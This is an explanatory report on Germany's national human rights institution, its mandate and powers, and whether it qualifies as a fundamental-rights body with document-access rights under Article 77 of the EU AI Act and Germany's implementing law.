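# The German Institute for Human Rights and the EU AI Act

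## What the German Institute for Human Rights is and what it may do

The German Institute for Human Rights (Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte) is Germany's national human rights institution, an independent body that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights. It was founded in 2001, is based in Berlin and gets most of its money from the federal budget. Its staff do research, advise politicians, report to the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and write opinions for courts. Some reports list it among the bodies that may demand documents on certain AI systems under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act. The German statute that governs the institute contains no such right, so a listing under the AI Act would give it a new power.

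### The Paris Principles and A status

The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 20 December 1993, set the standard for national human rights institutions. They call for independence from government, the broadest possible mandate, a constitutional or legislative text that sets out this mandate and the institution's composition, members from many parts of society, and enough money to do the work. They leave the institution's form open. In *Functions and Responsibilities of the German Institute for Human Rights*, the legal scholar Saitto (2026) contrasts Germany's institute model, built around research and monitoring, with the commission model in the Netherlands and the ombudsman model in Spain and Poland. The Principles make the power to hear individual complaints optional, so an institution without it can still comply in full.

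A committee of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) checks compliance. It has one member institution from each of four world regions, and the UN human rights office serves as its secretariat. An A status means full compliance and a B status means partial compliance. The German Institute for Human Rights explains on its website that institutions with A status may speak at the UN Human Rights Council and are reviewed again every five years. Those with B status are only observers. Institutions with A status can also vote and hold office in the institutions' own networks, including the European one, ENNHRI. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with A status as of 20 November 2024.

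The German institute has A status. GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023) records the latest decision. The committee recommended renewing the status at its session of September and October 2023, and the recommendation was final by 29 November 2023. Reviews follow a five-year cycle, so the next is due in 2028. The status affects the institute's standing at the UN but gives it no rights against a German ministry or company.

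### From a motion to a statute

The Bundestag voted unanimously on 7 December 2000 to set up the institute. (Saitto gives 28 November, which is the date printed on the motion.) The Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had jointly tabled the motion, which named the Danish human rights institute as the model and set out six fields of work: information, research, policy advice, education, international cooperation and dialogue within Germany. Nine people founded the association on 8 March 2001: two members of parliament, three people from the Forum Menschenrechte (a network of human rights organisations), three experts from international organisations, academia and the media, and one person chosen by the government.

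The institute's weak point was that it rested on a parliamentary motion, which was passed unanimously but was neither a constitution nor a statute. Sources disagree on whether the motion mentioned the Paris Principles. The German Institute for Human Rights (2010) wrote that it did so expressly, while Saitto cites an author who found no such reference. The accreditation committee still granted the institute A status, but it asked for a proper law in several reports, and the reaccreditation process eventually led to a deadline of October 2014, which Germany missed. The institute now stood to lose A status and its speaking rights at the UN, and the foreign minister at the time, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, publicly pressed for a law.

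The Bundestag passed a law on the institute's legal status and tasks on 18 June 2015. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung und Aufgaben des Deutschen Instituts für Menschenrechte (DIMRG)* (2015) records that the Bundestag combined a bill from the governing parties with one from the government and adopted the single text with the votes of all parliamentary groups. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states (Länder), approved this DIMR Act on 10 July. The Act gave the institute the statutory basis it had lacked but did much less for its powers, and Saitto describes the result with an older label from the literature, "a minimalist institution".

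### Legal form, money and boards

The institute is still a registered association under private law. It has two founding texts, the Act and its own statutes, and its *Mandate, tasks and functions* page reproduces both. According to Saitto, lawmakers chose the association form because a public-law body would have been dependent on a ministry. The constitutional freedom of association also makes it harder for a later parliament to dissolve the institute at will. But under section 1 of the Act, the association is Germany's national institution only "so long as" it carries out its tasks under the Act and follows the Act's rules on membership and boards.

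The Institute's core funding comes from the Bundestag's budget. This came to 5.4 million euros in 2024, when the Institute also received 3.2 million for federal projects and 270,000 from the Länder. The deputy director, Michael Windfuhr, gave these figures to the human rights committee on 28 January 2026, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record of the meeting, *Wortprotokoll der 16. Sitzung* (2026).

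A director and a deputy run the institute; in January 2026 they were Beate Rudolf and Windfuhr. A board of trustees appoints and supervises them, and approves the institute's plans and budget. Above both, at least on paper, is the general assembly of the association's members, which can amend the statutes. The board of trustees has 18 voting members:

- six whom the general assembly elects,
- three from the Forum Menschenrechte,
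- one from the German Disability Council,
- two members of the Bundestag's human rights committee,
- three academics and three representatives of civil society, all of whom the Bundestag appoints.

Another nine members have no vote. Eight come from federal ministries and commissioners' offices, and one comes from the Bundesrat. Ten voting members together can exclude them from discussions on strategic questions that concern the institute's independence.

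Section 2 of the Act frees the institute from instructions by the government or anyone else, lets it act on its own initiative, and leaves it to decide how to spend its money. GANHRI's committee accepted this as enough for A status but was not happy with the details. It objected to members of parliament voting on the board, to the Bundestag filling its seats without advertising them, and to the lack of any limit on how often directors can be reappointed. (Saitto describes the directors' term as renewable only once; the statutes set no such cap.)

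The first of these objections has some substance. At the January 2026 meeting, the Christian Democrat Jonas Geissler called parts of the institute's human rights reporting one-sided and urged Rudolf to stay neutral. Boris Mijatović, a Green member, thought this was inappropriate because Geissler sits on the board of trustees. Rudolf replied that warning of threats to the rule of law is part of a national human rights institution's job.

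### Tasks and treaty mandates

The Act lists six core tasks:

1. informing the public about human rights in Germany and abroad, which includes running a specialist library,
2. academic research and publication,
3. policy advice,
4. educational work within Germany,
5. dialogue and cooperation with others in the field, at home and abroad,
6. study of the lasting effects of dictatorships and armed conflicts on human rights.

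If it receives extra money, the institute also helps the government with reports on other countries and studies how German and European policy affects human rights in partner countries. Every year it must report to the Bundestag on its own work and on the state of human rights in Germany, and the Bundestag must respond officially.

The institute also has four mandates to monitor particular treaties. The dates and bases below come from its annual report to parliament (Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte, *Jahresbericht 2024*, 2025) and from Saitto.

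| Subject | Since | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of persons with disabilities | 2009 | Article 33(2) of the UN disability convention; since 2015 also sections 1 and 2 of the DIMR Act |
| Rights of the child | 2015 | Separate assignment to monitor the UN children's rights convention; not in the DIMR Act |
| Violence against women and domestic violence | 1 November 2022 | Assignment by the federal family ministry, under the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention |
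| Human trafficking | November 2022 | Assignment by the federal government, under a Council of Europe convention and the EU directive of 2011 |

The institute runs a monitoring body for each of the two UN conventions, on disability rights and children's rights. These bodies advise governments and courts on the conventions and inform the responsible UN committees about how Germany carries them out. Some Länder have also hired them. The disability body has worked for Berlin since 2012, North Rhine-Westphalia since 2017 and Saarland since 2020, and the children's rights body now has a mandate from Hesse. The institute also has two rapporteur offices, one on violence against women and one on human trafficking, which collect data from all levels of government and published their first full reports in 2024.

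Only the disability mandate has a legal basis in the Act. GANHRI noted in 2023 that the children's rights body had become permanent. The rapporteur offices, however, began as four-year pilots, with project funding from the family ministry that was due to end in October 2026. Windfuhr told the committee that the ministry had signalled an extension, and that the federal audit office regards such work as a permanent task that needs something better than project funding.

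The institute has also worked under contract since 2011 as the German research partner of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in Vienna. It writes country studies for the agency on subjects that include data protection.

### What it can and cannot do

Almost everything on these lists is a means of persuasion. The institute can study any human rights question, publish its findings, send recommendations to ministries and parliaments, and comment on draft laws. It can also submit opinions to courts as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider to the case who offers expertise. It does this both on its own initiative and at the request of courts.

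The institute's effect is easiest to see in the courts. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules that barred some persons with disabilities from voting, and its decision referred at length to an opinion the Court had requested from the institute. The Court also set out the institute's position in its 2021 decision on triage, meaning who gets intensive care when beds run short, and in a 2023 decision on marriages that minors had entered into abroad. Saitto finds the institute's view reflected in the Court's reasoning in the 2023 case. Judges do read the institute's opinions, but a citation doesn't prove that an opinion changed the outcome, and in the triage case the Court consulted several other third parties too.

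The institute cannot take up individual complaints. Saitto attributes this to the German legal system, where anyone whose rights a public authority violates can go to court, ultimately to the Constitutional Court, and where the Bundestag has a petitions committee. Letting a private association decide disputes between other parties would also be odd. In September 2001, however, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights called the institute's limits "especially regrettable" for social rights, which have fewer safeguards in Germany than civil and political ones.

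The Act also gives the institute no power to compel a ministry, an agency or a company to hand over documents. In GANHRI's 2023 report, its committee told the institute to keep lobbying for a stronger investigation function and for powers "to access information and data", which is good evidence that the institute did not already have them. The report credits the institute with investigations and hearings, but these must depend on voluntary cooperation. The institute has commissioned a legal opinion on what stronger powers would require under the constitution.

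The institute also cannot issue binding orders or impose fines. An authority that ignores one of its recommendations faces only public criticism and perhaps an awkward question in parliament.

### Its neighbours: the equality body and the data protection authorities

Two other kinds of public body do related work, and both handle individual cases. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency (Antidiskriminierungsstelle des Bundes) is Germany's equality body, the office that EU directives on racial and gender equality require each member state to have. People who believe they have suffered discrimination can ask it for advice. A government answer to parliament, published by the Bundestag (2026) in June, refers to the agency's yearly statistics on these requests. The agency cannot impose sanctions, which is the main criticism Saitto reports.

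The data protection authorities have broader powers. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information supervises federal bodies, while authorities in the Länder supervise their own administrations and most private companies. Anyone may complain to them under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which is unrelated to Article 77 of the AI Act. They can also demand information, order an organisation to stop processing data and, in many cases, impose fines. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring program rejected her because of her origin could seek advice from the equality body and complain to a data protection authority. The institute could study the practice and recommend a change in the law, but it could not take up her case.

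### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. It requires transparency about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems unregulated. Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products such as medical devices. The others serve the uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In each member state, one or more market surveillance authorities check whether systems comply with the Act. They can impose fines or order a company to correct a system or take it off the market.

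## Whether the institute is an Article 77 body

Whether the institute is an Article 77 body is unconfirmed. These are public authorities or bodies that a member state has listed under the AI Act as protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's consolidated list of these bodies and the notification that Germany had to send to the Commission would settle the question, but searches have found neither the list's German entries nor the notification. The list had 20 German entries in June 2026, so the institute may be on it. But FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, did not show the institute as identified in December 2024, and the institute's mandate fits the wording of Article 77 only loosely.

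### The evidence on the German list

Member states had until 2 November 2024 to publish their lists of Article 77 bodies. Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* reports that many met the deadline or at least disclosed part of a list. The best evidence on the institute itself is FRA's *NHRI Accreditation Status and Mandates* (2025), which sets out the mandates of national human rights institutions as of 1 December 2024. The Article 77 column in its table is blank for Germany. According to the text, 12 bodies had told FRA that they had been formally identified, but the table marks only ten, and FRA does not explain the difference.

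The institute's blank cell in FRA's table is only weak evidence that it is not an Article 77 body. Latvia's ombudsman also has a blank cell, but by June 2026 it was the only Latvian body on the Commission's list. FRA called the situation "still uncertain" for many institutions. Germany could also have added the institute later, since states must keep their lists up to date. FRA revises the table every year, and a newer edition would be better evidence.

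Later counts show that Germany named at least one body but don't identify which. Kroet (2025) reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* that only those two countries had appointed none by May 2025. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, counted 210 authorities in the other 25 countries. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the AI Act, found entries for all 27 states, with Germany, Belgium and Spain tied for the most at 20 each.

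Data protection authorities may account for most of the 20 entries. In a statement to the Bundestag, the federal data protection commissioner argued that the AI Act recognises these authorities as guardians of EU fundamental rights law (BfDI, 2026). Germany has 18 of them at federal and Länder level, including two in Bavaria. If the government listed them all, only two places would be left, and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency would be an obvious candidate for one. This is guesswork, but it shows that a list of 20 need not include the institute.

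No known official document confirms the claim that Germany notified the institute to the Commission. Private directories, such as PrivacyEngine's *AI Act Authority Tracker*, list the bodies by country, but they compile public information, so an entry there would be a reason to look for the notification, not a substitute for it. The opening section of Germany's implementation law, the KI-MIG, published in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), covers the authorities under Article 70, support for innovation and fines, but does not mention Article 77.

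Other governments have made the same question easy to answer. *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA, dates the Spanish notification to 31 October 2024 and names the listed bodies, including the country's ombudsman. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* page, on the Austrian government website, goes further by inviting any organisation that thinks it meets Article 77's requirements to send a short explanation and its legal basis, and offers to add it to the list after a review.

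### Article 77, paragraph by paragraph

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 77 in July 2026. It replaced the first paragraph, added two after it, and left the other three unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows the original text, under a notice that the law has changed.

Under the original text of Article 77(1), a body that supervises or enforces EU law on fundamental rights could request any documentation created or kept under the AI Act. The request had to concern the use of high-risk AI systems in Annex III, and the body had to need the documents for its mandate. It could ask the company directly, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority.

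Under the new text, published on EUR-Lex, the body sends its request to the market surveillance authority instead. It no longer has a separate duty to inform that authority, which now receives the request anyway. The right covers "information" as well as documentation, and the material must be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The body can still request only what it needs for its mandate.

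The new paragraph 1a requires the authority to grant access without undue delay. If the authority doesn't have the material, it must, where necessary, request it from the provider (the company that develops the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Paragraph 1 alone could seem to cover only documents already in the authority's files. Paragraph 1b also requires both sides to cooperate and assist each other.

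Having to go through the market surveillance authority makes little difference to a data protection authority, which can already demand information directly from companies. A recital to the amending regulation confirms that bodies keep any such power they already have. The institute has none, so even as a listed body it would depend entirely on the market surveillance authority. It might still get more information this way than by writing to companies itself, because a company will find it harder to ignore a regulator that can impose fines.

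Paragraph 1 also no longer refers to Annex III. On its face, the right now extends to documents on any AI system that the Act covers. This probably adds little in practice, since the Act requires little paperwork for systems that are not high-risk.

Paragraph 2 requires each member state to identify the bodies that paragraph 1 describes, publish a list of them, notify the Commission and the other member states, and keep the list current. "Identify" could mean that states merely record which bodies qualify, in which case an unlisted body that meets the description could claim the right of access from paragraph 1 itself. But a market surveillance authority would probably check the list first, and an unlisted body might have to go to court to get access.

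If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken EU law on fundamental rights, paragraph 3 allows the body to send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to test the high-risk AI system by technical means. The authority "shall organise" the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. It has no general discretion to refuse, although it could presumably dispute whether the documents were insufficient.

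Article 77(4) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which protect trade secrets among other things, to everything a body obtains. This would be awkward for the institute, because most of its work is publishing. It could publish its conclusions and recommendations but not a provider's confidential test results.

### When the documents will exist

Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but so far there is little documentation to request. The duties on high-risk AI systems in Annex III, which include keeping technical documentation, were due to begin on the same day, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are products or safety parts of products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow appointment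 of national authorities.

Providers of older systems may never have to write the documents. A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this exemption to further copies of the same model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged hiring program after December 2027 without writing the documents an Article 77 body would want to read. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

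### Whether the institute "supervises or enforces"

Article 77 covers national public authorities or bodies that "supervise or enforce" duties under EU law protecting fundamental rights. This wording favours counting the institute as an Article 77 body. The word "bodies" must add something to "authorities", and "supervise or enforce" includes bodies that supervise without enforcing.

Third, the institute monitors how Germany carries out the UN disability convention. The EU is also a party to that convention, so it is part of EU law as well as a German obligation. The institute's work on human trafficking is linked to EU law even more directly, because an EU directive requires each member state to have someone who reports on the subject. However, trafficking has little to do with most uses of AI, and reporting on a problem is different from supervising anyone.

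The institute's legal form counts against treating it as an Article 77 body, because it is a private-law association and the word "public" in Article 77 can be read as applying to "bodies" as well as "authorities". The institute could reply that parliament gave it its tasks by statute and pays for most of its work, which makes it public in every respect except its legal form. That is a reasonable answer, and a government that wanted to list the institute could rely on it.

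Its lack of powers is a bigger difficulty. The institute can't demand information from those it monitors or act on what it finds, as a regulatory supervisor normally can. For most purposes it also monitors the wrong party, since the disability convention binds states, while the companies that build and use hiring systems are subject to equality and data protection law. Article 77 grants bodies access only "within the limits of their jurisdiction", so a market surveillance authority could ask what an employer's software has to do with monitoring the German state. The institute would have to answer that the convention obliges Germany to protect disabled people from discrimination by private employers, and that it can't judge whether Germany does so without knowing how such software works.

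On the wording alone, then, Germany could defend listing the institute and could also defend leaving it out.

### Denmark, France and Greece

Other governments' choices show how they have interpreted Article 77. FRA's tables allow a comparison of institutions roughly similar to the German one. The last column gives the number of entries the Future of Life Institute counted for each country.

| Institution | Monitors UN disability convention | Equality body | Reports on trafficking | Article 77 cell, December 2024 | Country's entries, June 2026 |
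|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Institute for Human Rights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| National Consultative Commission on Human Rights (France) | Yes | No | Yes | Blank | 3 |
| German Institute for Human Rights | Yes | No | Yes | Blank | 20 |
| Greek National Commission for Human Rights | No | No | No | Yes | 4 |

The French commission is a closer match for the German institute than the Danish institute is. The French and German bodies have the same mandates in every standard category that FRA uses, and neither had been identified as an Article 77 body. The Danish institute's listing is a weaker precedent, although that institute was the model for the German one. The Danish institute is also an equality body, a role that the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency fills in Germany, and Article 77 expressly mentions the right to non-discrimination.

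The German institute has neither an equality mandate nor an ombudsman's role, unlike nine of the ten other institutions that FRA marks as identified. Six of the ten are equality bodies, and three, in Austria, Lithuania and Spain, are ombudsmen who deal with complaints of maladministration. An equality mandate did not guarantee identification, as the cell for Ireland's human rights and equality commission is blank.

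The tenth, the Greek commission, is the institute's best precedent. According to FRA, it promotes and protects human rights in general and has some smaller tasks, such as submitting opinions to courts, which the German institute also does. Greece still put it on a list of only four bodies. Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) notes that the Greek bodies keep their existing powers and independence, so Greece did not have to turn the commission into a regulator first. The example of one government out of 27 is weak support, but it shows that a member state can list an institution whose main tools are research and advice.

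### A blind applicant and a hiring system

Suppose that in 2028 a German company screens job applicants with an AI system that came on the market that year. Applicants take a timed online test, and the system scores them on their answers and speed. The test works badly with screen readers, so a blind applicant runs out of time, gets a low score and is rejected. Hiring is an Annex III use and the system is new, so its provider must keep technical documentation.

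If the institute were a listed body, it could proceed like this:

1. It would tie its request to its own mandate. It cannot take up individual complaints, so it would treat the rejection as a sign of a wider problem and ask whether such systems shut disabled people out of work, which is a question under the disability convention.
2. It would write to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI. It would ask for the system's technical documentation, above all any record of tests with disabled users.
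3. The agency would hand over what it had and get the rest from the provider or the employer. The law sets no fixed deadline for this, only "without undue delay".
4. The institute would look for evidence that someone had tried the test with a screen reader, and for the scores that resulted. A file showing that the provider knew of the problem and sold the system anyway might be all it needed.
5. If the file left the matter open, the institute would send the agency a reasoned request for testing. Testers could enter identical answers with and without a screen reader and compare the scores. The agency would have to organise the test and involve the institute closely.
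6. The institute would give its conclusions to the agency, which could order the provider to correct the system or impose a fine under the AI Act. The institute could publish recommendations, but it could not pass the provider's confidential documents to the applicant.

None of this would get her the job or compensation. For that she would have to sue the employer under equality law.

If the institute is not on the list, it can still ask the company for the documents, but the company can refuse. It can also complain to the Federal Network Agency, which became the complaints point for the AI Act on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities accept complaints from "any natural or legal person". This includes the institute, as a registered association, and the applicant, who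 could file the same complaint herself.

A complaint might lead to a thorough investigation, since these authorities can look at a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, but the agency would run it. Article 77 would not give an unlisted institute the right to see the file or have the system tested. The complaint would also have to allege a breach of the AI Act, for example that the provider had not checked its system properly for bias. Unfair treatment of the applicant under equality law would not be enough by itself.

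The institute could instead try to interest a body on the list. If Germany has listed the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency or the data protection authorities, any of them could request the documents within its own mandate, although the confidentiality rules would limit what it could share. If the applicant sued, the institute could offer the court an opinion on what the disability convention requires of employers. It would have to write that opinion without seeing how the test scored people who use screen readers, unless that evidence came out in the case.

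## The institute's place in Germany's AI Act implementation law

Germany's implementation law for the AI Act, the KI-MIG, does not mention the institute. It refers to Article 77 bodies twice, in its rules on complaints and on cooperation between authorities, but names none. The institute may still be on the German list, because the government can draw up the list without a statute and the right to see documents comes directly from the AI Act. However, the government's notes on the cooperation rules name the bodies it meant, and the institute is not one of them.

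### From draft to law

Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The federal digital ministry circulated a draft in September 2025, and the cabinet's bill followed in February 2026. The government sent it to the Bundesrat on 13 February, marked as especially urgent, and to the Bundestag on 9 March. The government explains its reasoning in the explanatory notes to the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

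The Bundestag's digital committee heard experts on 23 March. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, announced the plenary debate for 11 June, when the Bundestag voted on the bill. The Bundesrat cleared it on 10 July. Its consent was probably not required, since the opening formula of the published law mentions only the Bundestag and would normally mention the Bundesrat's consent if the law needed it. The law came into force on 29 July, four days before the AI Act's general start date. The same package amended the whistleblower protection law, which now covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

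### Who supervises what

The text that the Bundestag passed makes the Federal Network Agency the default supervisor and then carves out large exceptions.

| Supervisor | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | All systems that the law does not assign to another authority, including those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure |
| Existing product regulators | Systems in products that they already check, such as medical devices |
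| BaFin, the federal financial regulator | Systems directly linked to regulated financial activities, such as credit scoring |
| Authorities of the Länder | Systems that public bodies of the Länder supply or use, and systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising |
| Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency | Systems for policing, migration, border control, justice and elections, unless the Länder are responsible |

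The Länder run most of Germany's police forces and its schools, so their exception is significant. The government's reason is that the constitution does not allow a federal agency to supervise the authorities of the Länder, which are states in their own right. If the blind applicant in the earlier example had applied to a city administration instead of a company, an authority of her Land would supervise the city's use of the software. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Länder may delegate their supervision to it.

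The work under the bill is spread across federal, Länder and municipal authorities. The estimated cost to public administration is about 49 million euros a year, of which 33 million falls on the Länder and their municipalities. The Federal Network Agency is estimated to need 43 posts.

The independent chamber exists because the AI Act sets stricter conditions of independence for supervising AI used in policing, migration and justice. A member state can give this task to its data protection authorities or to another body that meets the same conditions. Germany put the chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, and its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. They decide by majority, may not take instructions from anyone and must report to the Bundestag every year. Staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it.

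The chamber cannot examine whether the police were right in a particular case to use remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. The federal government wanted to avoid conflicts with the courts, which can already review these decisions.

Supervisors also have weaker powers over public authorities than over companies. They cannot fine a public authority. Before they act against one, they must inform whoever oversees it and allow time for a reply. They can skip the wait in urgent cases, unless the authority is a law enforcement agency.

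The federal tax authorities have even more protection. The Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the AI Act against them, and if the two don't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. According to the bill's notes, the ministry must then act independently and impartially, but it would still be judging authorities it oversees. These limits matter for the institute because its treaty mandates mostly concern what the state does, and even a well-documented finding about a federal authority's AI system could not lead to a fine.

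Private users of AI systems face additional fines of up to 50,000 euros. One is for failing to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights where the AI Act requires it. Another is for failing to explain a decision to a person entitled to an explanation, and this fine applies to hiring.

### Complaints and cooperation

The Federal Network Agency passes each complaint about a breach of the AI Act to the responsible supervisor and tells the complainant who received it. If the complaint also falls within the remit of an Article 77 body, the agency must forward it to that body. The complaints system must be easy to use and accessible to disabled people. The law sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint.

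Section 9 requires market surveillance authorities, Article 77 bodies and other authorities to tell each other about planned measures when a case affects their responsibilities. They must also share findings that the others need for their work. It lets them exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary.

If Germany has listed the institute, it would take part in this exchange. The institute and the Federal Network Agency would each have to inform the other of measures they planned in a shared case. It is less certain whether the institute would receive complaints, because the agency forwards only those within a body's remit. The institute would have to argue, as with a request for documents, that its monitoring of the disability convention covers a complaint about hiring software.

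The German wording makes the institute's legal form a bigger obstacle. The law refers to an authority or "öffentliche Stelle" (public body) under Article 77(1), so "public" applies to "body" more clearly than in the English text of the AI Act. However, several other sections of the law use the Federal Data Protection Act's narrower definition of a public body, while the two references to Article 77 do not, so they don't clearly rule out a private association.

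If the institute were not listed, it would not take part in exchanging information about particular cases, but it could still advise. The law sets up a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency. The centre must regularly involve civil society, trade unions, business and academia, and it can also call on outside experts.

### The bodies the government had in mind

The bill's notes on section 9 give examples of authorities that supervisors should involve, including the data protection authorities, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, the Federal Cartel Office and the federal cybersecurity office. The notes also list the anti-discrimination offices of the Länder, provided Germany names them under Article 77. These offices may therefore also be among the 20 German entries on the Commission's list.

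The notes also refer to the UN convention on children's rights. They name the Federal Agency for Child and Youth Protection in the Media as the body responsible for these rights, although the institute has monitored the convention since 2015. The drafters may have chosen the agency because they were writing about protection from harmful media, but this would have been a natural place to mention the institute.

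The cost estimate likewise has no line for the institute. It allows about 249,000 euros a year for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's share of the cooperation, and the bill gives the federal data protection commissioner 4.6 posts. The omission is only weak evidence about whether the institute is on the list, because an estimate of costs to public administration might leave out a private association anyway. If the government did list the institute, it doesn't seem to have budgeted for the extra work.

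The law also does little to make the list easier to find. Parliament amended the government's bill to require the Federal Network Agency to publish the names and tasks of the market surveillance authorities on its website, but did not add the same requirement for Article 77 bodies.

### The dispute over fundamental-rights supervision

It is unclear whether the institute commented on any of the drafts. The German government says in the bill that it considered the submissions it received and that none substantially determined the content, but this passage does not name the organisations that sent them. The criticisms below come from others, not the institute.

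The government considered a single authority for all AI systems but decided this would take too long to set up. It also rejected leaving everything to the Länder, because companies need uniform rules. For policing, migration and justice, it argued that giving the work to the data protection authorities would create unclear responsibilities and conflicting interpretations, and would make several authorities compete for the same few AI specialists. It added that these authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation.

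The argument about staff is good, since one small specialist team is easier to build than several. The argument about conflicting interpretations is weaker, because the law already divides supervision among BaFin, the product regulators and 16 Länder. A Land could also choose its own data protection authority to supervise its police, so the split the government wanted to avoid may happen anyway.

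The government also wanted no duties for companies or citizens beyond those in EU law, and the law adds none. The law leaves out the Article 77 bodies, but including them would have been consistent with this aim. The AI Act already requires Germany to list them, and naming them in the law would have placed no burden on companies.

One of Hesse's main complaints was that the ministry draft named no Article 77 bodies, even though data protection and anti-discrimination offices have important expertise. The Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation raised this in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, which was agreed with six other state ministries. Hesse could not tell whether the federal government had already named the bodies elsewhere, or when it would. The statement dates from after August 2025, at least nine months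 after the deadline for publishing the list.

Hesse otherwise favoured the draft, supporting the central role of the Federal Network Agency and welcoming the absence of stricter national rules. But it doubted that the chamber was fully independent in areas such as biometrics and policing. It also warned that product regulators would have to judge risks to fundamental rights, which are outside their usual field, and wanted the coordination centre to have a binding duty to support them.

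The Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation got little of this. The final law names no Article 77 bodies, although the Commission's list had German entries by June 2026. The rules on the chamber are the same as in the cabinet's bill. The coordination centre must support other supervisors on request, which meets part of the demand. Hesse had also criticised the complaints procedure for lacking deadlines and failing to involve the relevant bodies. The law now requires the agency to forward complaints to Article 77 bodies but still has no deadlines. Parliament also did not adopt Hesse's suggestion that authorities share their findings within a week.

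In her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), written for the March hearing, the federal data protection commissioner called the government's remark about data protection and product regulation a problematic generalisation. She pointed out that the AI Act itself uses the independence of data protection authorities as the standard for supervising the most sensitive systems. She also rejected the idea that protecting fundamental rights conflicts with regulating products, since the AI Act is meant to do both.

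The commissioner mainly wanted clearer procedures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an authority that has to examine a data protection question in one of its own cases must cooperate with the responsible data protection authority. She wanted the law to spell this out for AI systems that pose a risk. Data protection authorities would write binding guidelines for the market surveillance authorities, which in complex cases would also have to obtain the data protection authorities' assessment and take it into account.

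Parliament left the relevant paragraph unchanged. Supervisors must involve the data protection authorities when a case touches their remit, but the law doesn't specify how, or what happens if the two disagree. The BfDI also asked for confirmation that data protection authorities interpret the AI Act's rule on when providers may process sensitive personal data, but the law doesn't provide it. The law gives these authorities a defined role in the agency's regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems, but this was already in the bill.

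AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions, also raised the question of independence and called for a public register of AI systems. The only register in the law is closed to the public. It covers high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, and public bodies of the Länder don't have to use it. The Federal Network Agency may share entries only with other bodies that have a role under the AI Act, which could include Article 77 bodies, and only if the agency's own work requires it.

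### The planned evaluations

The bill's notes provided for one evaluation of the supervisory structure within three years. The final law requires two, and the government must report to the Bundestag on both. The first is due by late January 2028, less than two months after the duties on high-risk AI systems in Annex III begin, so it will contain little about how well those duties are enforced.

The second is due by late July 2029 and must examine whether supervision is effective and innovation-friendly and involves little bureaucracy. The law does not list the protection of fundamental rights among the criteria. The government must take account of the views of consumer groups, trade unions, employers and civil society organisations, and the institute could contribute its own assessment to this process whether or not it is an Article 77 body.

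## The institute's positions on AI, alone and through its European network

The institute has published on AI and automated data processing, mostly on how the state uses them, especially in policing and asylum. The most detailed demands on the AI Act come from its European network, ENNHRI, whose statements are not the institute's own. It is unconfirmed whether the institute has ever asked Germany to list it under Article 77.

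### Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is unequal treatment that results from the output of a computer system. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger 2026) gives the example of a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its biometric identity check did not recognise him. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with groups that appear too rarely in its training data.

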